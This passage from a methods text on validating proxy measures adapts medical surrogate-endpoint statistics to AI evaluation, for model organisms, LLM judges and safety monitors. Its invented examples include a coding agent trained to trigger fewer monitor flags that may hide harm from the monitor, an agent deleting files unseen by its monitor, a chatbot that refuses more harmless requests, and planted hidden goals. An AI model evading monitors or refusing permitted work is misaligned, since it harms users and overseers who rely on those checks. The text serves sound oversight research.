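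A randomised trial in which only some participants may use a model can show the effect of access to it. The conclusion applies to those participants, that task and that version of the model. If the real task is too dangerous, the researchers must use a similar harmless one, and the trial cannot test whether the two are similar enough.

Researchers can check whether a tool recovers the components they used to build a synthetic dataset. They have done this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler parts. Failure is strong evidence against a tool, but success is harder to interpret because real networks may not have the structure that the researchers built into the data.

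Model organisms, which researchers deliberately build to misbehave, apply the same idea to a whole model. The researchers know what behaviour they planted, so they can check whether an auditing tool finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools this way. A good result shows that the tool finds that kind of behaviour when researchers plant it by that method.

The way a quirk is planted in a model greatly affects how easily it can be found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools that look for a quirk in a model's internal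 activity. In most cases, the tools did much better on some versions than on others, but the training methods did not rank consistently. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. It was harder still to find in models that had learned it from another model's transcripts.

A fair objection is that this validates one proxy against another, because the tool's score stands in for a full investigation and the planted quirk for a hidden goal.

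Medicine has the same problem with treatments for smallpox or nerve gas, because nobody can ethically expose volunteers to either to test a treatment. Since 2002, FDA has been able to approve such treatments based on animal studies, and FDA's *Animal Rule Information* sets out four conditions. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the poison or germ does its damage and how the product prevents it. The product must work in more than one species, unless a single species is a well-established model for humans. The animal study must measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival. There must be enough data to choose an effective human dose. The maker must still show that the product is safe in people, study its benefit in real use if an occasion arises, and tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness comes only from animals. FDA approved the smallpox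 drug tecovirimat this way in 2018.

AI researchers can meet the second condition by requiring a tool to work on several models and several ways of planting a behaviour, which would have exposed the lottery that Szablewski and colleagues found. They can also check that the model with the planted behaviour is otherwise sound. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes that such a model should show the behaviour reliably, keep the abilities of the model it came from, and produce text and internal activity that look natural. None of the eleven earlier projects it reviewed had fully reported on general conversational ability.

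Damage of this kind can make a tool look worse than it is. The logit lens is a tool that translates a network's internal activity into the words it points towards. Across 19 of the cake, food and submarine models, Wang and colleagues found that it did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A planted behaviour can therefore be unrealistically easy to find because the training left traces, or unrealistically hard because the training damaged something else in the model. A failed test is clear evidence against a tool only if the model was not damaged in this way.

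The first condition is the one that AI researchers cannot meet for hidden goals. A monkey with anthrax has the same disease as a human with anthrax, but nobody knows whether a model trained to mention submarines has anything in common with a model that acquired a hidden goal during ordinary training. The criteria of Wang and colleagues do not settle this, because they compare the deliberately trained model with the model it was made from, and a model that became deceptive by itself might not resemble the model it started as.

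Using several reference outcomes with different weaknesses helps, unless they also have a weakness in common. If a confident tone fools both the judge and the experts, the two will agree, and the judge will look valid. The claim should therefore name the reference outcome. Others can build on "finds quirks that we planted in small models by four methods", whereas "detects hidden goals" goes beyond the evidence.

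### A filled-in specification

Medical researchers have a checklist for this step. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists nine items that a trial's plan should cover if its main outcome is a surrogate. Researchers seemed to need one. Of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that relied on a surrogate, only 37 discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

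Suppose that a company runs an app that answers the public's questions about medicines. About twice a week, it edits the written instructions that the underlying model receives. Pharmacists currently check each edit, and the company would like an LLM judge to take over. Its specification might look like this, with the SPIRIT-Surrogate item numbers in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release an edit without a pharmacist's review |
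| Proxy (8.1) | Change in the share of replies that the judge marks dangerous, on 2,000 fixed questions |
| Outcome it replaces (8.1) | True outcome: people harmed by the advice. Reference outcome: share of live replies that a pharmacist marks dangerous without knowing which version wrote them |
| Intervention class | Edits to the instructions. New models, further training and new tools are outside it |
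| Population | Adults asking in English about their own medicines, through this app and its current model |
| Tolerable risk | At most a 5% chance that a released edit makes dangerous replies more common. One life-threatening reply halts the release |
| Reason for a proxy (12.1) | Pharmacists need 33 hours per edit, the judge a few minutes |
| Other proxies considered (12.2) | User ratings (users may not recognise bad advice) and complaints (too rare) |
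| Evidence of validity (12.3) | Output-level: judge and pharmacists agree on 91% of replies. Trial-level: none |
| Sample size (14.1) | Nobody knows yet how large an effect on the proxy would predict a benefit. Pharmacists will review the next 100 edits, reading 500 live replies from each version |
| Later checks (20b.1) | After that, pharmacists review a random tenth of the edits that the judge would have released |
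| Harms the design may miss (22.1) | Needless refusals, which the judge marks safe. Dangerous replies rarer than about 1 in 170 |
| Informing those affected (26a.1) | A notice tells users that the company tests edits with an automatic score |
| Data sharing (31c.1) | The company publishes both effects for every edit, without the conversations |

The most useful entry is "none". Item 12.3 is a prompt to give the evidence of validity, or to state that it is lacking, both in general and for the particular setting. Without that prompt, the company would probably have recorded only the 91%.

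The table also helps the company estimate how much work is involved. At two minutes a reply, reading 1,000 replies for each of 100 edits takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two pharmacists for a year. Even then, the error rate could exceed the 5% target. In Schultzberg's simulations with 100 past changes and the same target, the average error rate was 3.3%, but a fifth of the simulated datasets produced a rule that exceeded the target. If the company expects to stop editing the instructions within a year or two, it may do better to keep having pharmacists read the replies.

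Companies may be tempted to skip the notice to users, and medical trials have done little better. Manyara and colleagues could not find any published trial plan that told participants about the surrogate, so they adapted one as an example. Follow-up is also poor, as only 27% of the cardiovascular trials published in three leading journals between 1990 and 2011 that relied on a surrogate led to a later trial that checked the real outcome.

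Manyara and colleagues provide a companion checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, for reporting the finished study. Under it, researchers should state in the summary that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it stands in for. They should interpret the result in light of how well the surrogate has been validated and, if the main outcome combines several measurements, report the effect on each. The company could therefore announce that an edit reduced the share of replies its judge marks dangerous, but not that the edit made the app safer. If its score combined dangerous replies with needless refusals, the company would have to publish both figures, because an assistant can avoid giving dangerous advice by refusing every question.

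## Testing a proxy within a single experiment, and why passing is not enough

A team often starts with only one experiment in which it measured both the proxy and the reference outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) introduced the standard test for this situation, and most later single-experiment methods are attempts to fix its weaknesses.

### The Prentice criteria

Prentice wanted researchers to be able to test a treatment's effect on S in place of its effect on T. The treatment should affect S if and only if it affects T. He deliberately left effect size out of the definition because a yes-or-no link is easier to apply.

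That definition can't be checked directly with one experiment, so Prentice derived conditions on the data. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four. P(T | S) means the probability of T among cases with a given value of S.

- The intervention changes the proxy: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- The intervention changes the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T)
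- The proxy predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
- Once S is known, Z gives no further information about T: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The last condition is Prentice's main criterion. Suppose that S is 1 if a monitor flags an AI agent's work and T is 1 if the work is harmful. Flagged work must then be harmful equally often in both arms, and so must unflagged work. If both hold, the arms can differ in harm only because they differ in how much work the monitor flags. With α for the effect on the proxy and β for the effect on the outcome, as before,

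β = α × [P(T | S = 1) − P(T | S = 0)]

If flagged work is more dangerous than unflagged work, fewer flags must mean less harm.

This guarantee holds only for a proxy with two values. Buyse and Molenberghs give invented data for a proxy with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome in both arms. The treatment moves some patients from the middle level to the bottom and others to the top. These effects on the outcome cancel exactly, so 56% of patients have the outcome in each arm, even though the treatment changes S and the main criterion holds.

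The average score can even improve while harm increases. Suppose a judge gives transcripts a severity score of 0, 1 or 2, and transcripts with those scores have a 0%, 1% and 20% chance of real harm, respectively, in both arms. In the control arm, 10% of transcripts score 0, 80% score 1 and 10% score 2. With the intervention, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The average score falls from 1.0 to 0.8, but the rate of harm rises from 2.8% to 6.2%. A team that uses a graded score should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores.

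Even when a proxy has only two values, it can be hard to define it so that it meets the main criterion. Prentice considered evaluating breast cancer screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths from the disease. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that might kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women are equally likely to die after such a diagnosis. Choosing the threshold for a monitor's flag involves the same conflict.

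Like Fleming, Prentice tied validity to the treatments being compared. He thought evidence for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. In one large trial, improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not brought the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to trigger fewer flags from its monitor. It runs 1,000 episodes with the old version and 1,000 with the new one, and experts read all 2,000. The numbers are invented.

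| | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 episodes, 50 harmful (50%) | 40 episodes, 20 harmful (50%) |
| Not flagged | 900 episodes, 18 harmful (2%) | 960 episodes, 67 harmful (7%) |
| Total | 1,000 episodes, 68 harmful (6.8%) | 1,000 episodes, 87 harmful (8.7%) |

Flags fall by 60%. If flagged and unflagged episodes were harmful at the same rates as in the control arm, the new version would produce 40 × 0.50 + 960 × 0.02, or about 39 harmful episodes, but the experts find 87.

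The intervention clearly changes the proxy, and the proxy clearly predicts harm in both arms. The main criterion fails because an unflagged episode is harmful 2% of the time in one arm and 7% in the other. That difference is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise in total harm, from 68 to 87, is less certain. It is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. If the company had compared only the totals, it might have reported a large fall in flags and no significant change in harm, and missed the problem that splitting the episodes by flag reveals.

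The experts could find this only because they read unflagged episodes. If they had read only the flagged ones to save time, they would have found half of them harmful in each arm. The monitor would have seemed as accurate as before, and harm would have seemed to fall from 50 episodes to 20.

The table also gives some evidence about the cause. Harmful flagged episodes fell by 30 while harmful unflagged ones rose by 49, so the total rose by 19, from 68 to 87. If the agent had only learned to hide the same harm from the monitor, the total would have stayed at 68. The 19 additional episodes are either new harm or chance.

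### The proportion explained and the relative effect

The main criterion asks researchers to show that an effect is absent, which a significance test cannot do. A small experiment may find no difference between the arms simply because it is small. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the treatment's effect on T, and β_S its effect on T when comparing cases with the same S. Then

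proportion explained = (β − β_S) / β

The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is 100% if no effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion exceeds, say, 50% or 75%.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. The drug reduced the odds of a heart attack or death from coronary disease by 23%. Among men with similar cholesterol after a year, the reduction was 12% and no longer statistically significant, so cholesterol passed the Prentice test. On the logarithmic scale they used, cholesterol explained half of the drug's effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

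A more precise estimate requires an effect on T that is large relative to its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of the treatment effect when it explains all of it. That chance is at most 39% if the effect is twice its standard error and 92% if it is four times. The coding agent's effect on total harm is about 1.6 standard errors, so reaching four would take roughly 6,300 episodes per arm, all read by experts. Few teams will have that much data, and Buyse and Molenberghs note that anyone who can measure the effect on T that precisely has little need for a surrogate.

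The proportion explained also need not lie between 0 and 1. In the coding example, the intervention adds 19 harmful episodes per thousand. After adjustment for flags, using the control arm's rates for the prediction, it adds about 48. The flags therefore "explain" (19 − 48) / 19, or about −150%, of the effect. (Freedman and colleagues would have stopped before this step, because their procedure first checks whether the treatment's effect differs between levels of the surrogate, as it does here.)

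A more basic objection appears in Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*. For normally distributed measurements they show that

proportion explained = λ × ρ × α / β

where ρ is the correlation between S and T within an arm and λ is the spread of T divided by the spread of S. Suppose that a treatment raises S and T by the same amount, and that S and T are perfectly correlated within each arm, but T varies twice as much. Anyone who knows a patient's S and treatment can then predict T exactly, yet the proportion explained is 200%, and Prentice's main criterion fails. Changing only the precision with which researchers measure S would change the figure again.

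Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting two numbers instead. One is the association between S and T within an arm, which measures individual-level surrogacy. The other is the relative effect:

relative effect = β / α

Multiplying a new intervention's effect on S by this ratio predicts its effect on T. They illustrate both measures with a trial of interferon in 190 people with a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart within six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines within a year. Interferon turned out to be harmful. The surrogate occurred in 54% of treated patients and 37% of those on placebo, and the outcome in 54% and 38%.

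In the tests, early loss of sight appeared to meet all four Prentice criteria, and patients with it had about 19 times the odds of the later loss. The estimated relative effect was 0.94, meaning that the treatment affected the two measurements almost equally, but the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The proportion explained was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%. Ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval for the relative effect to between 0.73 and 1.20.

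The relative effect is more practical for AI teams because it needs only the two treatment effects. The Prentice test and the proportion explained need S and T for the same cases, which Schultzberg's customer-support example lacks. But using the ratio for the next intervention assumes that it will stay the same, and a single experiment cannot test that because it gives only one value. In the coding example, the relative effect is 19 / (−60), or about −0.3. Taken literally, this would mean that getting more flags would reduce harm.

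### Principal surrogacy

The flagged episodes in one arm may also differ from those in the other. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but the intervention then affects which episodes get which value of S. For example, the new coding agent might trigger a flag only on the hardest tasks, while the old one also triggered flags on ordinary tasks. Comparing flagged episodes would then mix the effect of the training with the difficulty of the tasks.

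In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping cases by what S would be under each treatment. Each case has two potential values, S(1) with the intervention and S(0) without it, and likewise T(1) and T(0). Since the pair S(1), S(0) does not depend on which arm the case is assigned to, comparing outcomes within such a group is fair. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call S a principal surrogate if it meets two conditions:

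- Causal necessity: in groups where S(1) = S(0), the intervention has no average effect on T.
- Causal sufficiency: in groups where S(1) and S(0) differ by more than some fixed amount, the intervention does have an average effect on T.

Nobody can observe both S(1) and S(0) for the same patient. The problem is easier in HIV vaccine trials, because almost nobody has an immune response to HIV on placebo, so S(0) is known. Gilbert and Hudgens use a measurement taken before vaccination to predict how placebo patients would have responded to the vaccine. This requires another assumption, that the earlier measurement gives no further information about the risk of infection once the vaccine response is known.

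Without such help, the data may not determine the answer. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a review of this approach, concludes that statistics will be of limited use when researchers poorly understand the marker or the treatment's side effects. Both problems are common with AI proxies.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, consider a range of ways in which patients' unobserved values could be related to their observed ones. They then look for the version of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects in the worst of these cases. In simulations, the method gave a surrogate almost no weight when the data could not rule out that it indicated the wrong direction of effect. This caution means the method sometimes discards a useful surrogate.

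AI developers can get closer to the missing values than doctors can. They can run both versions of an agent many times on the same task, from the same starting point, and measure each version's flag rate and harm rate. For a good proxy, tasks where the flag rate stays the same should also show no change in the harm rate. The method suits fixed test tasks but not live conversations, because a user can't return to the same starting point and begin again. It also needs enough runs per task to distinguish real changes in the flag rate from chance.

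### The surrogate paradox

If the rise in total harm is real, the coding example fits the pattern of a surrogate paradox, in which an intervention improves a proxy that is associated with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from VanderWeele, a statistician who studied how this happens. If the answer to all three is "probably not", the proxy is less likely to mislead, although the answers are a matter of judgement.

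**Could the intervention harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy?** The antiarrhythmic drugs seem to have done this. In AI, suppose a monitor reads only the messages an agent sends to its user. A developer trains the agent to finish tasks faster, and it starts sending fewer alarming messages but also deleting files without making a backup, which never appears in a message. Buyse and colleagues point out that if a side effect is independent of the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict larger benefits. But if the side effect grows in proportion to the improvement, it may cancel the benefit entirely.

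A proxy may correlate with an outcome because both have a common cause. Suppose an agent asks for permission before risky actions. Episodes with many requests end badly more often, because dangerous tasks lead to both requests and accidents. If a team took fewer requests as a sign of safety and trained the agent to ask less, accidents would increase, because each request gives a human the chance to prevent one.

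**Might the intervention change the proxy in cases where the proxy doesn't matter?** Suppose that a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and that refusing a request prevents any harm from it. The old version refuses 198 harmless requests and 90 dangerous ones. After more training, the chatbot refuses 396 harmless requests and 80 dangerous ones. Total refusals, the proxy, rise from 288 to 476, which looks like greater caution. But the extra refusals are all of harmless requests, where refusing prevents no harm, and the number of dangerous requests the chatbot answers doubles from 10 to 20.

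A large enough experiment would usually reveal each of these problems as a failure of Prentice's main criterion. In the chatbot example, the harm rate among answered requests roughly doubles, but even with 10,000 requests per arm, the difference between 10 and 20 harms is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Errors can also cancel, for instance if a difference in the kinds of tasks flagged offsets the harm that bypasses the proxy. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that passing the standard tests does not rule out the paradox.

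### Why one good experiment does not validate the next

Even a perfect result in an enormous experiment would show only how S relates to T under one intervention, and the team wants to use S to judge others. Schultzberg proved that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent, so a proxy can pass the test in every experiment and still not predict the result of the next one.

Imagine that a team tests many changes that make an agent check its work more often. Each change adds either one or two checks per task, and it affects the quality of the work only through those checks. In some experiments the checks catch mistakes, while in others the agent "corrects" things that were right. Following Schultzberg's construction, there are four equally common kinds of experiment:

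| Checks added (α) | Effect of each check on quality | Total effect on quality (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +½ | +1 |
| 2 | −½ | −1 |

Every experiment meets all four Prentice criteria, because within each one a given number of checks corresponds to the same average quality in both arms. But a new change has a 50% chance of improving quality, whether it adds one check or two.

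A proxy can also fail the test in every experiment and still predict perfectly, if each change raises S and T equally but through separate mechanisms. Suppose one such change raises a judge's average score and users' average satisfaction by 5 points each. If two cases both score 70, one from each arm, the case from the intervention arm still has an expected satisfaction 5 points higher. Z therefore gives information about T that S does not, and the main criterion fails.

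So a failed test does not always disqualify a proxy, because random error in the proxy is enough to cause a failure. The direction of the unexplained effect helps distinguish a noisy proxy from a dangerous one. The proxy in the satisfaction example misses part of a benefit, but the flags in the coding example miss harm, and the team should stop relying on them until it knows why.

### When the test is worth running

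A single-experiment test is most useful for rejecting a proxy early, before anyone pays for a long series of experiments. The test need not be expensive. In the coding example, experts could read all 140 flagged episodes and a random 300 unflagged ones from each arm, a total of 740 instead of 2,000. They would expect to find about 6 harmful unflagged episodes in the control arm and 21 in the other, and would detect a difference of that size roughly five times out of six.

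The test is also relevant when the next decision concerns the same intervention. If experts have labelled the first thousand episodes of a new agent's trial run, the company can use those labels to interpret the monitor's flags in the next few thousand, as long as the agent, the tasks and the monitor stay the same. To judge a different change to the agent, the company needs evidence from many experiments.

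Some proxies cannot be tested this way. If the proxy is an alert that only the new safeguard produces, the control arm has no alerts, so nobody can compare how alerts relate to harm in the two arms. Gilbert and Hudgens describe the same difficulty with immune responses that only the vaccine produces. One solution is to run the safeguard in the control arm too, recording its alerts without acting on them.

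## Testing a proxy across many interventions

One intervention gives a single pair of treatment effects, α on the proxy and β on the outcome. Predicting the next intervention's effect on the outcome from that pair means drawing a line through the origin and one point, as Molenberghs (2022) points out in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The usual remedy is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Each intervention counts as one observation, however many patients or transcripts went into it.

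### Collecting the experiments

Researchers first gather every past intervention in the class for which someone measured the effects on both the proxy and the outcome, including the interventions that failed. For each intervention i, they need the two estimated effects (a on the proxy and b on the outcome) and the variance of the random error in each estimate (v and w), which is the square of its standard error.

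If both measurements come from the same patients or transcripts, the researchers also need the correlation between the two errors. An arm that happens to contain sicker patients will look worse on both measurements, so chance alone can make the two effects correlate.

When trials are scarce, medical statisticians sometimes treat each hospital in a large trial as a small trial of its own. Molenberghs did this with the 36 centres of the interferon trial from the previous section and reports a trial-level R² of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.86). An AI team could split an experiment by customer or type of task in the same way. But every centre tested the same drug, so this R² measures how well the relationship holds from place to place and is much weaker evidence about a different drug.

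### Modelling true effects and noise

The standard model has two layers, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints*, call the within-study and between-study models. In the first layer, each estimate is the true effect plus noise:

aᵢ = αᵢ + error with variance vᵢ

bᵢ = βᵢ + error with variance wᵢ

In the second, the true effects differ from one intervention to the next. The simplest assumption is that they follow a bivariate normal distribution, which looks like an elliptical cloud of points on a chart. Five numbers describe the cloud: the average effects m_α and m_β, the variances V_α and V_β, and the covariance C. The covariance is positive if interventions that do more for the proxy tend to do more for the outcome. Then

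trial-level R² = C² / (V_α × V_β)

Nobody observes the true effects. Noise spreads out the estimates, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. To correct for this, researchers subtract the noise:

V_α = variance of the a's − average of the v's

V_β = variance of the b's − average of the w's

C = covariance of the a's and b's − average covariance of their errors

The last term is zero if the two measurements use separate cases and their errors are unrelated. The correction removes only random noise, so it does not help if an LLM judge is biased towards one version of a system.

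A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression line that predicts b from a. Bujkiewicz and colleagues object that this treats the measured effect on the proxy as exact, which can make predictions overconfident. In 1997 the statisticians Daniels and Hughes proposed a model that keeps the noise in both measurements and relates the true effects directly:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + deviation with variance ψ²

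Weir and Taylor explain that for a perfect surrogate, λ₀ and ψ² are zero and λ₁ is nonzero. The intercept λ₀ is worth reporting because, if higher values of the outcome are better, a clearly negative λ₀ means that interventions that leave the proxy unchanged tend to do harm, probably through a route that doesn't involve the proxy.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Suppose that a team measures only the proxy for a new intervention and finds an effect x, with noise variance v. Under the bivariate normal model,

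predicted β = m_β + [C / (V_α + v)] × (x − m_α)

unexplained variance U = V_β − C² / (V_α + v)

Molenberghs divides the uncertainty of such a prediction into three parts. The first is the error in measuring the new effect on the proxy, which the team can reduce by measuring more cases. The second is the error in the estimates from past interventions, which shrinks as the number of those interventions grows. The third is (1 − R²) × V_β, the variation in outcome effects that the proxy cannot explain, which only a better proxy would reduce, not more data.

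The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy from which the team can infer a benefit at its chosen risk of error. Medical researchers usually draw a 95% prediction band around the fitted line and find where the edge of the band crosses zero benefit. Schultzberg gives a formula for the bivariate normal model:

threshold = m_α + (z√U − m_β) × (V_α + v) / C

Here z is 1.28 for a 10% risk and 1.64 for 5%. Replacing z with −z gives a lower threshold, below which the team can reject the change. The formula assumes that the five numbers describing the cloud are known, so it leaves out the second part of Molenberghs' uncertainty.

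### A worked example

Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent shows where such thresholds come from. The proxy is the percentage of replies that a judge marks correct, and the outcome is the percentage of problems that the agent resolves. In the team's log of 200 past changes, the average change raised the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4, those on the resolution rate have a variance of 0.09, and the R² between them is 0.6. Their covariance is therefore √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or 0.465.

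A typical experiment measures the effect on the score with a standard error of 1 point and the effect on resolution with a standard error of 0.3. That adds noise variances of 1 and 0.09, so the estimates in the log have variances of 5 and 0.18. Without a correction, the team would calculate

R² = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

The share of the spread in the estimates that is real rather than noise is 4/5 for the score and 0.09/0.18 for resolution. Multiplying 0.6 by both shares gives the same figure as before, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the noise variances restores 0.6. Without this correction, a team would see only 0.24 and might abandon a useful proxy.

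The team now tests a new change with the judge alone, again with a standard error of 1 point. Each extra point on the judge's score raises the predicted resolution by 0.465 / 5 = 0.093 points. The unexplained variance is 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 = 0.0468, so the standard deviation is 0.216.

- **To release a change at 10% risk**, the team needs a predicted benefit of at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. An average change already brings 0.05, so the score has to account for the other 0.227. That takes 0.227 / 0.093 = 2.44 points more than the average of 0.5, or **+2.94**.
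- **To reject a change at 10% risk**, the team needs a prediction of −0.277 or worse, which is 0.327 below average. That takes a score 0.327 / 0.093 = 3.52 points below 0.5, or **−3.02**.

About 14% of changes score above the upper threshold and 6% score below the lower one. The remaining 80% go to a full experiment. The risk of a wrong decision is 10% only for a change exactly at a threshold. About 5% of all released changes fail to improve resolution, which is less than 10% because most of them scored well above the upper threshold.

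If the team had fitted an ordinary regression to the raw log, they would have mistaken the noise in past experiments for real unpredictability. They would then have set the release threshold at about 5.1 points, which only one change in fifty would have reached.

Grading about four times as many replies also lowers the release threshold, to 2.36 points, because it halves the standard error of the score. Doubling the standard error raises the threshold to 5.18 points.

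### How high R² should be

The true R² is 0.6 for all three of those thresholds, which is a good reason not to judge a proxy by R² alone. R² would also be 0.6 if the covariance were negative, and improvements in the score would then predict worse results for customers. R² can also depend on how researchers record the outcome. In the interferon trial, Molenberghs' estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.38 when vision is a yes-or-no measurement instead of a continuous one.

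Health agencies have mostly avoided fixed cut-offs. Weir and Taylor found only one agency, Germany's IQWiG, that discusses specific numbers. It regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and rejects a surrogate if the correlation is 0.7 or less (an R² of 0.49). Weir and Taylor quote a summary that applies this second cut-off to the lower end of the interval, while *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* applies it to the upper end. If a surrogate has been tested in few trials and its interval for R² runs from 0.3 to 0.9, IQWiG would reject it under the first reading but leave the question open under the second.

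*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the German values arbitrary, and *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) says the same of thresholds in general. It reports that some statisticians accept any correlation above 0.5, while recent publications call a correlation strong above 0.8 and weak below 0.6. The British and Canadian agencies instead ask companies to quantify the uncertainty in the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome, and to include that uncertainty in their estimates of a drug's value. Australian guidance asks for the intercept, the slope, R² and the surrogate threshold effect.

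A fixed cut-off makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower standard after seeing its results. An AI team can get the same protection by choosing its tolerable risk in advance and using the threshold effect to decide. It should still report R² with a confidence interval, because a wide interval suggests that the threshold is uncertain too.

### How medical markers have fared

Few of the markers that researchers have tested this way have turned out to be good surrogates. Walia, Haslam and Prasad's *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* reviewed 15 analyses of cancer surrogates that FDA published between 2005 and 2022. Only one found a strong correlation with overall survival. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* looked at approved uses of cancer drugs where no survival benefit had been documented. Published studies had examined the surrogate for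 38 of these uses, and they found a high correlation with survival for 10, a moderate one for 7 and a low one for 21.

Many other markers have not been tested this way. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 FDA cancer drug authorisations that relied on surrogates. For 61% of them, there was no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. The Institute for Progress describes a 2024 review of 37 markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. The review found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the marker to effects on patients for 22 of the markers, and only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA's published table of more than 200 markers that it has accepted or would accept does not give the strength of the evidence for each.

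A good marker can still show a weak correlation. Simon and colleagues point out that patients with some slow-growing blood cancers now live so long that trials record few deaths, and that effective later treatments can hide a drug's effect on survival. When there are few deaths, the estimates are noisy, which lowers the observed R², as in the support-agent example. But the marker remains unproven until someone has better data.

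The same marker can also be a good proxy in one disease and a poor one in another. Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. Its trial-level R² with overall survival is 0.94 in Molenberghs' analysis of advanced ovarian cancer and 0.57 in an analysis of colorectal cancer. Simon and colleagues list an estimate of 0.15 for follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer.

### Twelve years to validate bone density

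Bone density was an easier candidate. Doctors had used it for decades to diagnose osteoporosis, the disease that makes bones fragile, and nearly every trial of an osteoporosis drug had measured it. Yet SABRE, the academic project to validate it, began in 2013, and the FDA accepted the marker only in December 2025.

The Institute for Progress explains why it took so long. The project pooled existing patient-level data from 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. Many companies and research groups held the data, and some datasets had changed owners. The researchers had to find each dataset and negotiate its transfer while doing their regular jobs. They had assembled and analysed the data by 2018, and the regulatory process took another seven years. The project raised only about $2 million, while a single trial that counts fractures can cost more than $500 million.

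For the main calculation, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. They compared each drug's effect on hip bone density with its effect on fractures. These are the results for the trials that measured density after 24 months:

| Type of fracture | Trials | R² (95% confidence interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
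|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 14 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Outside the spine | 15 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 14 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |

The last column shows how much more than placebo a drug must raise density before researchers can infer that it prevents fractures. A gain of 2% over placebo is enough for spinal fractures but not for hip fractures.

Measuring density sooner makes it a weaker surrogate. After 12 months, the R² for spinal fractures was 0.59.

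Even for the spine, the lower end of the interval is far below the German standard for high reliability. FDA (2025) accepted the marker only as the 24-month change in hip density in trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The marker is also valid only for comparing groups, and *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* notes that the decision does not show that a patient whose density rises is less likely to break a bone.

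Bone density has also failed as a proxy. In an earlier trial, fluoride raised bone density without reducing fractures, because it changes the chemistry of bone and makes it denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that break down and rebuild bone. The intervention class should therefore exclude drugs that work like fluoride.

### A test on headlines

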